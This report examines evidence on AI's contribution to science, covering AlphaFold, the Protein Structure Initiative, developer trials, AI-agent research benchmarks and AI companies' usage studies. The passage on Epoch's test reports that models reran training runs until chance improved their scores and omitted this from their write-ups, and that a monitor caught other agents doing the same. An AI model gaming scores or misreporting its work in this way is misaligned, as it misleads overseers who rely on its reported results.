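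Experimenters had good reasons to continue. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were clearly in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts one default shape, while a biologist may need the shape a protein takes when a drug is attached. A less flattering reason is that tenured specialists may prefer to keep doing what they were trained to do.

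AlphaFold changed how laboratories determine protein structures. Most use X-ray crystallography, in which they grow crystals of a protein, send X-rays through them and reconstruct the structure from the resulting pattern. The reconstruction is much easier with molecular replacement, which starts from a similar structure, such as one predicted by AlphaFold. Among proteins with no similar solved structure, just under half of the experiments used this technique before AlphaFold's release, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. But 87 percent of the structures that laboratories solve resemble one already solved, so AlphaFold helps most with a small part of their output, and mostly at the last step, after they have produced and crystallized the protein.

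### Why users gain more than the field

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) reports a much larger effect among AlphaFold's users. The study counted researchers as users once their work cited one of the main AlphaFold papers, and matched them with similar researchers in structural biology. Users submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures but published only 2.5 percent more papers, about the same gain as for users of other new methods in the field. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, where Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work, kept control of the methods and the report.

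*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's own review, describes the result as an increase of over 40 percent in novel structures. The study's figure of 45 to 49 percent refers to all experimental structures, though the study also found that AlphaFold users' structures differed more from known ones.

A gain this large among users is compatible with a nearly flat total. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report that 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold2. If the laboratories behind them deposited 47 percent more because of AlphaFold, then for every 100 structures actually deposited, they would have contributed about 14 without it instead of 20.5, and the total would have been 93.5. AlphaFold would then have raised the total by about 7 percent, which is hard to see in fluctuating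 quarterly counts. The calculation is rough, because the two studies define use differently.

The true rise is probably smaller because of selection. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that, despite the matching, differences in resources may have influenced who adopted AlphaFold.

A gap between AlphaFold users and other laboratories can also come from redistribution, without any growth in the total, because laboratories compete for grants and for time at the same X-ray facilities. Suppose that two groups of laboratories each deposit 100 structures a year, and that AlphaFold then helps one group win more facility time, so that it deposits 120 and the other 80. Users are now 50 percent ahead, but the total is still 200.

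### New proteins or familiar ones

The total can also stay flat while laboratories change which proteins they study. Sun and colleagues examined 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank and called a structure novel if nobody had solved a closely similar protein more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the novel share was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. Nearly all of that gap comes from assuming the decline would have continued at the same pace, because 1.2 points a year for almost three and a half years is about 4 points.

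AlphaFold is a plausible cause because papers citing it covered 38.3 percent more novel proteins than other papers of the same period, and Sun and colleagues found no significant break in the novelty trend of those other papers. If scientists who were already planning to study novel proteins had simply started citing AlphaFold, the other papers should have become less novel than their earlier trend implied. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out an effect from laboratories reopening after the COVID-19 pandemic.

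Structures from papers citing AlphaFold fit the experimental data less well than others, but the difference disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures made from X-ray data of the same resolution. AlphaFold users had taken on harder proteins, so a simple comparison would have made AlphaFold's effect on quality look worse than it was.

Mohnen and Gans (2026) reach a less optimistic conclusion about novelty in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold2 predicts with usable confidence, and followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. Compared with a protein that AlphaFold cannot predict at all, a fully predicted one received 41 percent more new structures after the release. Among proteins that already had a structure, the increase was 64 percent. Few proteins are entirely unpredicted,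 so comparing the best-predicted quarter with the worst is more realistic. In that comparison, the increase was 14 percent overall and 21 percent among proteins that already had a structure.

First structures of unsolved proteins fell by an estimated 31 percent, but part of that decline seems to have started before AlphaFold. Laboratories that did solve a new protein were more likely to pick one with a solved relative. Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects. A prediction makes experiments to find a protein's basic shape less valuable, but it makes experiments that need that shape as a starting point easier. Laboratories solved more structures with other molecules attached or in alternative shapes, and fewer with an entirely new type of fold. If that continues, future AI systems will have fewer unfamiliar structures to learn from.

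The two studies conflict partly because they define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues count a protein that shares half its chain with a solved one as novel, while Mohnen and Gans treat it as close to known structures. The samples also differ, since Sun and colleagues cover the whole archive and Mohnen and Gans follow only SwissProt proteins listed before 2017. These differences don't fully explain the conflict, because Sun and colleagues found the break in trend mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently, and Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures in that group.

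| Study | Reported change | Compared with | Implication for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | No visible change in experimental structures | Years before the release | Flat |
| Hill and Stein | 16 to 25 percent more papers on unsolved proteins | Papers on solved proteins | Unknown, since papers may have shifted between groups |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | 45 to 49 percent more structures | Matched non-users | About 7 percent more, if AlphaFold caused the whole gap |
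| Sun and colleagues | Novel share of structures 4.4 points higher | Continuation of the earlier decline | None, since this is a share |
| Mohnen and Gans | 41 percent more structures | Proteins that AlphaFold cannot predict | Unknown, since experiments may have shifted between proteins |

### Who paid for AlphaFold

AlphaFold is free for its users because DeepMind paid for the staff and the computing, including whatever it spent on versions that did not work. Hassabis and colleagues give no figure for either in their review, so a funder cannot work out the project's cost from it.

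The training data probably cost far more. According to Mohnen and Gans, AlphaFold2 learned from about 170,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein put the cost of solving one structure at $100,000 or more, so replacing the collection would cost about $17 billion. That may be too high, because many entries show the same protein under slightly different conditions, which costs less than solving a new one. AlphaFold also used public databases of protein sequences to compare related proteins across species.

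Whether to count the cost of the archive as part of AlphaFold's cost depends on the question. The archive would have existed in 2020 without DeepMind, so it belongs in the baseline for an estimate of what AI added. But a funder who wants a similar system in a field without such an archive must pay for both the archive and the system. The credit cannot be split neatly between the data and the AI, because the predictions required both.

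More computing without AI would not have been enough. A chain of 100 amino acids can take more than 10^100 shapes, so no computer can try them all. Programs that simulated the physics of folding were unreliable and worked only for small proteins. Other programs could model a protein from the known structure of a related protein with very little computing, but they did poorly when there was no such structure.

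### The same problem with money and no AI

The Protein Structure Initiative, which the NIH ran from 2000 to 2015, shows what a large budget achieved before AlphaFold. Its mission, according to NIGMS (2007), the NIH institute in charge, was to make the structures of most proteins "easily available from knowledge of their corresponding DNA sequences", which is very nearly what AlphaFold does. The plan was to build automated laboratories, solve the structures of representative proteins from large families, and use those structures to model the other members.

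Norvell reports in *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* that the first phase cost $270 million and produced 1,200 structures, or $225,000 each. As the laboratories improved, the reported cost fell to $138,000 in the last year of that phase and to $94,000 in the next. These figures depend on which spending is counted. Jeremy Berg, then director of NIGMS, put the budget of the four largest centers at about $40 million a year, and dividing that by the year's 425 structures gives $94,000. Dividing the whole program's $65 million by the same number gives about $153,000. Failures are also a large part of the cost. Fewer than 3 percent of the proteins the initiative selected ended up as structures in the archive, according to Mohnen and Gans.

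The initiative planned to spend $600 million in its first ten years. Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins* reported up to $290 million more for the last five years. RCSB PDB's *Structural Biology Highlights* counts nearly 7,000 structures in all, or about $127,000 each. In the last phase, when the initiative concentrated on proteins important in biology and medicine, it produced 1,833 structures for up to $158,000 each.

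The initiative broadened the archive for a time, and its centers contributed about 40 percent of the world's unique new structures in 2005–2006. In NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* (2007), an expert panel praised the automated methods but concluded that the large centers were not cost-effective, since most of their structures had little connection to biological questions. The panel also found that the new structures had not made computer models much more accurate, and that the initiative had spent little on improving the models. Berg disagreed about the models' accuracy and pointed to progress in the latest prediction contest.

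The initiative therefore spent nearly $900 million without modern AI and produced about 7,000 structures and better laboratory methods, but no general way to predict the remaining structures. Even if AlphaFold had cost a hypothetical $1 billion, the same money at the initiative's average cost per structure would have added only about 8,000 structures to the roughly 130,000 unique ones in the archive. Under any plausible budget, AI has a large advantage over buying more experiments for predicting structures.

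The comparison still somewhat overstates AlphaFold's advantage. The best other use of the money might have been research on prediction methods, which the initiative neglected. The initiative's structures also make up about 4 percent of the structures AlphaFold2 trained on, and probably a larger share of their variety, because 71 percent of the initiative's early structures were novel, compared with 16 percent of everyone else's. Part of AlphaFold's achievement was therefore a delayed return on the initiative's spending.

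### What 200 million predictions are worth

Descriptions of AlphaFold often cite both the number of its predictions and the cost of experiments. Google's *Economic Opportunity* says that AlphaFold predicted 200 million structures and that investigating one protein costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hassabis and colleagues equate the predictions with hundreds of millions of years of experiments. At $100,000 each, determining 200 million structures by experiment would cost $20 trillion.

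Without AI, scientists would have solved the structure of one protein in a family and modeled its relatives, as the Protein Structure Initiative did, rather than solving every protein. Mohnen and Gans sort about 573,000 SwissProt proteins into 127,000 groups of similar chains, of which about 24,800 had a solved member by 2025. At $100,000 each, solving every protein in SwissProt would cost $57 billion, while solving one in each remaining group would cost about $10 billion. Some of these proteins would cost far more than $100,000, and some could not be solved at all.

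Many of the predictions also have no user yet. Only 14 percent of the proteins in SwissProt, which contains those that biologists consider most relevant, had even one paper on anything other than their structure between 2017 and 2024. The 99.7 percent of predictions outside SwissProt are for proteins that mostly receive less attention. When a biologist does need a structure, a prediction of the default shape may not replace the experiment. AlphaFold has so far saved close to no money on experiments, because laboratories are running as many as before.

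A more useful estimate is how much money would have been needed to produce the same change in research. Hill and Stein's middle estimate is 22 percent more papers on unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones. If those were all additional papers, a funder would have had to raise spending on these proteins by about 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.7, and by about 95 percent at 0.3. If scientists only moved from one group to the other, papers on unsolved proteins increased by about 11 percent, and the equivalent rise in spending is 17 to 43 percent. Both ranges may be too low, because getting scientists to change topics costs extra.

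## Controlled experiments with researchers and with AI agents

AlphaFold became available to every laboratory on the same day, but some had far more money to use it with. In a controlled experiment, the organizers decide who works with AI and can give both groups the same time, money and computing. Software development and AI research suit such experiments because many tasks take hours or days instead of years, and a computer can often score the result.

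### Programmers with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

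The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reported results for returning and new developers separately. The last column below converts the change in time into work done per hour. For example, taking 18 percent less time per task means doing 1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22 times as much work per hour.

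| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Work per hour compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19 percent | +2 to +39 | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, follow-up | −18 percent | −38 to +9 | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, follow-up | −4 percent | −15 to +9 | 1.04 |

METR considers the follow-up results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. If AI halved the time for a third of a developer's work and made no difference to the rest, the true saving would be 17 percent, but the trial would find no saving if the developer held back that third. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably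 larger than the one it measured. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the developers who disliked working without AI.

The design controls well for resources because each developer worked with and without AI on the same projects for the same hourly pay, so talent and budget cannot explain the difference. The no-AI tasks did not come with anything of equal value to the AI, so the comparison leaves out what the AI cost. At $50 an hour, an 18 percent saving is worth $9 for every hour the work would otherwise have taken, and the developer gets more done per dollar if the AI costs less than that. Developers who run several agents at once may spend more, and METR found their working time hard to measure because they did other work while they waited.

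### Free access to GitHub Copilot

GitHub, the website where most open-source developers keep their code, ranks developers and has given those above a threshold free access to its AI programming tool, Copilot. Manuel Hoffmann and four co-authors used that threshold as the studies of grant cutoffs did, as they explain in GitHub's *Inside the research*. Their data cover more than 187,000 developers from July 2022 to July 2024, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025).

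Developers with free access to Copilot spent more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects. The money saved probably doesn't explain this, because a subscription is worth very little compared with a developer's time. But developers below the threshold for free access could buy Copilot themselves, which shrinks the measured effect, as when rejected grant applicants find other funding. The study therefore estimates the effect of free access and probably understates the effect of using the tool.

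It is also hard to estimate the effect on output from this result. When maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, write more code and spend less time coordinating, a project benefits only if it needed code more than coordination. The tool available at the time mostly completed lines of code, and today's agents can do much more.

### The disowned study of a materials company

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to show how much AI contributes to industrial science. The Decoder, which had covered its results, later reported that the paper had been discredited. Toner-Rodgers had claimed that at a materials company with more than 1,000 researchers, teams that used AI found 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations than teams without it.

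In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's paper, or in the truth of the research (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). A confidential review had begun that February, after the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both thanked in the paper, raised concerns. MIT told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the paper, and when he did not, asked the site that hosted it to mark it as withdrawn. He is no longer at MIT.

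Student privacy laws prevent MIT from publishing what the review found, so the figures are not evidence for either a large or a small effect of AI. Acemoglu and Autor went public because the paper was already influencing projections of what AI would do for science. Any forecast or literature review that relies on the 44 percent figure needs to be redone without it.

### Agents with a score to improve

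Experiments can control resources more strictly with AI agents than with people, because an agent works within whatever budget the organizers set. However, the human data used for comparison are usually weak. In July, METR (2026) noted that most good benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or only a score that people reached after 8 or 40 hours.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses computing as its unit of measurement. The benchmark has eight unpublished problems in AI development. The model under test designs and interprets the experiments, but the same coding agent always carries them out, so a model cannot win just by programming better. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline, which is harder for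 the model to beat than the average.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning the baseline would need 2.3 times as much computing on experiments to reach the same score. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert run.

Being 2.3 times as efficient with compute has the same effect as having 2.3 times the compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' elasticities for computer vision, 0.145 to 0.176, that would make progress only 13 to 16 percent faster. Sherburn's trends also suggest a low elasticity. The models' compute efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores double only every 14.6 months. If both trends describe the same improvement, the elasticity of the score to compute is about 3 / 14.6 ≈ 0.2. The saving in expert salaries is an additional gain.

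In another study, the agents had a much bigger advantage in the number of tries. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026; a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied GPUs) gave agents ten problems in AI safety, such as making a small model less likely to lie under pressure. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them against several benchmarks and read one another's results. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

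For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this (confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours).

The table compares the resources each side had, using Chen and colleagues' costs of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

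| | Agents, for one problem | A researcher, for one idea |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Five agents for up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Cost of that time | Up to $960 | Up to $1,200 |
| Methods tested | About 150 | 1 |
| Computing for training | About 75 GPU-hours | About 1.5 GPU-hours |

The labor budgets were similar, but the agents had about 150 times as many tries and 50 times as much computing. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either did not help or damaged the model's general abilities, and some of those faults might have been easy to fix on a second try. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

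The highest of many noisy scores is also partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest would be about 8 points too high on average, compared with about 3 points for the highest of four human ideas. Luck can't explain all of the agents' gains, because on every problem their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But it could explain part of their lead over the researchers. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the researchers 20 percent, but a chart in the paper for the same problem compares the agents' best ideas with the average human idea.

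The agents' advantage seems to come mostly from the number of tries, since they usually needed hours to pass the best human idea. Credit is hard to divide between AI and compute because a laboratory could not have tested 150 methods in two days without agents to write and run them, but the agents could not have found the best method with one try each. Measuring what the agents add would require giving the researchers 75 GPU-hours and two days to revise their ideas.

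Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, using the same model, problems and computing for both. The two sets did about equally well. For problems of this kind, then, a researcher's first idea adds little once agents can search the literature and test at scale. The researchers had still chosen the problems, and people had built the benchmarks.

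### Agents with an open question

Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with something new. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the human researchers' paper or could use the internet.

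The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the two methods at similar training times, the figure dropped to 15 percent, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from extra training time. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. A monitor caught Chen and colleagues' agents doing the same thing, which was their most common form of cheating. To make a fair comparison, experimenters therefore need to know how many attempts were made to get the reported score, as well as how many GPU-hours were used.

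In one respect, the Epoch test was harder on the agents than an equal-budget trial would be. Owen and Bye chose a human method that had worked, and many researchers had surely tried others that failed. The agents had to match that success, but a typical human project with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have produced nothing. Still, knowing the answer did not close the gap, since newer models whose training data probably included the paper fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text.

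Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how a model for data tables could detect that its data had changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days per question, with $3,000 for the AI and $500 or $100 for GPUs. The original authors graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

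The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they gave up on those hypotheses too soon. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours testing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours when the first gave encouraging results. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no signal of that kind would work. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

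The authors had more resources than the agents. They had worked on their questions for months, and a month of one researcher's time costs about $24,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. The agents' two papers cost about $1,500 and $1,300 in AI and GPU time. A larger budget would probably not have helped the agents, because both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent, even after a 24-hour extension. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

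The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are far below borderline. Two questions are enough to show that the agents can fail this way, but not how often.

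Both this study and Chen and colleagues' used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes from the task. In the safety experiment, the agents could use a benchmark to check within the hour whether a method worked. For the NeurIPS questions, they had to judge for themselves what would count as an answer. Agents can turn compute into results when they have a quick, reliable score, but more compute has so far helped little without one. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of AI research has such a score, and the same is true of other sciences.

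### Four groups of researchers

No experiment described here separates the effect of AI from the effect of money for working scientists. A factorial trial would do so by randomly assigning researchers to four groups: one gets nothing extra, one gets money or compute, one gets AI, and one gets both. If the cash is worth as much as the AI and researchers can spend it as they like, the trial also compares AI with the best other use they can find for the money.

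Suppose the groups publish an average of 10 papers with nothing extra, 10.7 with money, 11 with AI and 12.5 with both (these figures are invented). AI then adds 1 paper for a laboratory on its old budget and 1.8 for one with more money. The difference of 0.8 is the interaction, the part that neither AI nor money produces alone. Bianchini and colleagues' data on AI and supercomputers suggest that the interaction may be large, but a trial with only two groups cannot detect it.

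The number of researchers needed depends on how much output varies from person to person. A common rule for comparing two groups is

n = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

where n is the number of people per group. It gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. (The 16 rounds up 15.7.) Papers per researcher vary a lot, so assume that the standard deviation equals the mean. To detect a 7 percent effect, the size of the gain that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants, the trial needs 16 / 0.07² ≈ 3,300 researchers per group, or about 13,000 in all.

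Adjusting for participants' past output can reduce that number, because past output predicts part of the variation in later output. If the two have a correlation of 0.7 (an assumption), the adjustment removes 0.7² = 49 percent of the variance, and the trial needs about half as many people.

| Effect to detect | Researchers per group | With adjustment for past output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 3,300 | 1,700 |
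| 10 percent | 1,600 | 820 |
| 20 percent | 400 | 200 |
| 40 percent | 100 | 50 |

METR needed only 16 developers because it compared tasks done by the same person and measured how long they took, which is known within days. A trial that counted papers would need more people, because papers take years and each researcher writes only a few. With 200 scientists per group, it could detect an effect like the 36 to 60 percent that Kusumegi and colleagues associated with language models, but it would probably miss one like the 5 percent that Qian and colleagues found in NIH awards.

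These numbers are for comparing two of the groups. If AI and money don't interact, the analyst can compare everyone with AI to everyone without it, which takes only half as many people. Detecting an interaction of 7 percent takes twice as many, about 6,500 per group, because the estimate combines the chance variation of all four group averages. Researchers in the same laboratory also share tools, so it is safer to assign whole laboratories. With five researchers in each and a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues' output, the number needed to compare two groups rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 5,900 researchers per group.

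Giving the 6,600 researchers in the two money groups an extra $50,000 a year would cost $330 million a year, or 0.7 percent of the NIH's 2026 budget. A funder could cover part of this with money it was going to award anyway, for instance by holding a lottery among proposals close to the funding cutoff.

The harder problem is keeping the comparison groups away from AI. In the survey that Aiken and colleagues cite, 58 percent of researchers used it in 2025. If the same share of the no-AI groups used it, the measured difference would be 42 percent of the true effect. The required number of researchers grows with the inverse square of the measured difference, so a trial that needed 3,300 per group would need about 18,500. Forbidding AI would bring back the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up.

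A workable trial would let everyone keep using the chatbots they already have and give the AI groups something they could not easily buy, such as $50,000 worth of agent use a year. The money groups would get the same amount for staff, equipment or computing, but not for agents. For scientists who already use some AI, the trial would compare the effect of funding more of it with the effect of funding other research needs, which is the choice funders now face.

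## Speed-ups reported by scientists and by AI companies

No funder has yet run such a trial. Much of the evidence on AI in ordinary research comes instead from scientists' own estimates of the time they save and from records of how they use AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large study of this kind in the fall of 2026. Each company sells the AI it studied and employs some or all of the study's authors. Only the companies hold the usage records, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

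### Seven hours a week

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed over 600 scientists and classified about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Most of the authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and others come from MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

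A scientist who works 45 hours a week (an assumed figure) and saves seven of them could do 45 / 38 ≈ 1.18 times as much work. Checking the AI's output may reduce this gain. Codreanu told Scientific American that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). If the seven hours don't already allow for checking, subtracting a quarter leaves 5.25 hours saved and a factor of 1.13.

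Even this is a gain in working time, not in discoveries. Saved hours work like extra staff, so with the weight of 0.7 used earlier for staff, 13 to 18 percent more working time yields 9 to 13 percent more research. The gain is smaller if the hours are saved at a step that was not holding the project back. In the survey, 44 percent of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A laboratory that can test only ten hypotheses a month gains nothing from having 20, unless AI also helps it pick the better ones.

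The seven-hour figure may be wrong. Google recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People also judge their own speed poorly, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 400 social scientists with randomly assigned access to its coding agent started 14 percent more projects in six months than a control group, but did not submit or post more papers. The extra projects may still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to produce one. Simple comparisons of users with non-users make AI look more effective, but they may partly reflect who uses it. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, those at top universities were 40 percent more likely to use coding agents.

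### What the usage records measure

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, such as to ask for a correction. In a survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who sign up for an AI plan probably think better of AI than their colleagues do, and their expectations don't show that AI has already sped up discovery.

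Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park Jeong-hwan, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the method. The sessions date from August and September 2026 and come only from individual plans, so they leave out people who use Claude through an employer's account. A language model assigned each session to one of 7,262 research tasks. It identified the correct field for 83 percent of 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, and the correct task for 69 percent. Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers.

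For each kind of work, the table compares its share of sessions with its share of scientists' research time. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6 percent | 33.7 percent | 48.1 percent |
| Writing and communication | 16.0 percent | 32.0 percent | 17.6 percent |
| Data gathering | 28.6 percent | 11.5 percent | 11.9 percent |

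Anthropic counted the sessions, but the time shares are estimates from SciNet, a research-task dataset built with a language model. The surveyed researchers ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as the most important activities, but they don't use Claude most for either. Computer scientists are 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 percent of the Claude Code sessions.

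These records show where scientists use AI. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes these as the areas where AI already performs well. The records don't show how much AI helped, because a scientist who spends an afternoon fixing a bad analysis and one who finishes a good analysis in ten minutes may each count as one session.

### From hours to a doubling of output

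Anthropic had to add assumptions to estimate a speed-up. The report's lead authors, who include the economist Benjamin Jones, call the results scenarios, not forecasts. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the main assumptions.

In the first scenario, all scientists use AI at its present level of ability. Anthropic rated the share of each task's hours that AI could take over, on a five-step scale from none to all. By these ratings, AI could take over between 27 and 52 percent of research hours, with a median of 38 percent. Anthropic priced a researcher at $95 an hour and an AI agent at $30 an hour, and assumed that an agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour, so work that used to cost $95 would cost $6.

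These numbers nearly determine Anthropic's results, which run from a speed-up of 1.35 in art to 2.02 in statistics. AI reduces its part of the work by a factor of 95 / 6 ≈ 16. With that factor, the simple speed-up formula gives 1.34 for a field where AI takes 27 percent of the hours and 1.95 for one where it takes 52 percent.

| Scenario | Computational fields | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
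| All scientists use AI at its present ability | 2.02 in statistics, 1.96 in computer science | 1.41 in chemistry |
| AI does 75 percent of non-physical work | About 7 in statistics, 8 in computer science | 2 to 3 |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 | 3 to 4 |

The 16 is simply the cost ratio again. If agents cost half as much, the ceiling would be about 32. Laboratory sciences stay far below it because physical tasks take up about 40 percent of the hours there. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Jones considers typical, making a share s of the work a times cheaper speeds up research by

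1 / ((1 − s) + s/√a)²

With s = 0.6 and a = 16, this is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15)² ≈ 3.3, which falls within Anthropic's range.

The scenarios include the cost of the agents, so they come closer to a resource-adjusted effect than a count of hours saved does. But a field can reach the full cost ratio only if almost all of its spending is on researchers' time. Jones estimates the non-labor share of R&D at about a third. If a computer science group spends a third of its budget on computing and other things that AI does not make cheaper, s is at most two thirds, and the same formula gives a ceiling of 4 instead of 16.

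The 38 percent also seems hard to reconcile with Google's survey. According to SciNet, scientists spend 63.4 percent of their time on work other than research tasks, such as teaching and reviewing, which Anthropic left out. In a 45-hour week that leaves 16.5 hours of research, and 38 percent of that is 6.3 hours. The scientists in Google's survey say they already save slightly more. They may also use AI for teaching and reviewing, spend more of their time on research than SciNet's figure implies, or overestimate their savings. If the savings are real and come from research, much of the gain in Anthropic's first scenario has already happened and should be visible in output. 新智元 wrote as if Claude had already doubled output in statistics, but Anthropic did not measure output in any field.

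### Agents inside OpenAI

AI companies use far more AI in their own research than academics do, and their computing budgets are also growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August. The investor Tomasz Tunguz put the figure for late March at $14. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reported $2,400 a day.

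At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed for an AI researcher, a day's work costs $1,200, half as much as the AI. If salary and AI were the only costs, the budget per researcher would have tripled, and the same money without AI should have multiplied output by 1.4 at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 2.2 at 0.7. These factors are too high, because OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models and its researchers also use a lot of computing for experiments. If salary and experiments together cost $5,000 a day (an invented figure that OpenAI could replace with a real one), $2,400 of AI would raise the budget by 48 percent, and the factors would be 1.12 and 1.32.

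In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Suppose such a task takes a person three hours, and delegating it and checking the result takes 20 minutes. At a success rate of 23 percent, delegating first and redoing the failures takes 2.64 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.13. At 46 percent, it takes 1.95 hours, a speed-up of 1.54. Doubling the success rate can therefore much more than double the time saved, in this case from 21 minutes to just over an hour.

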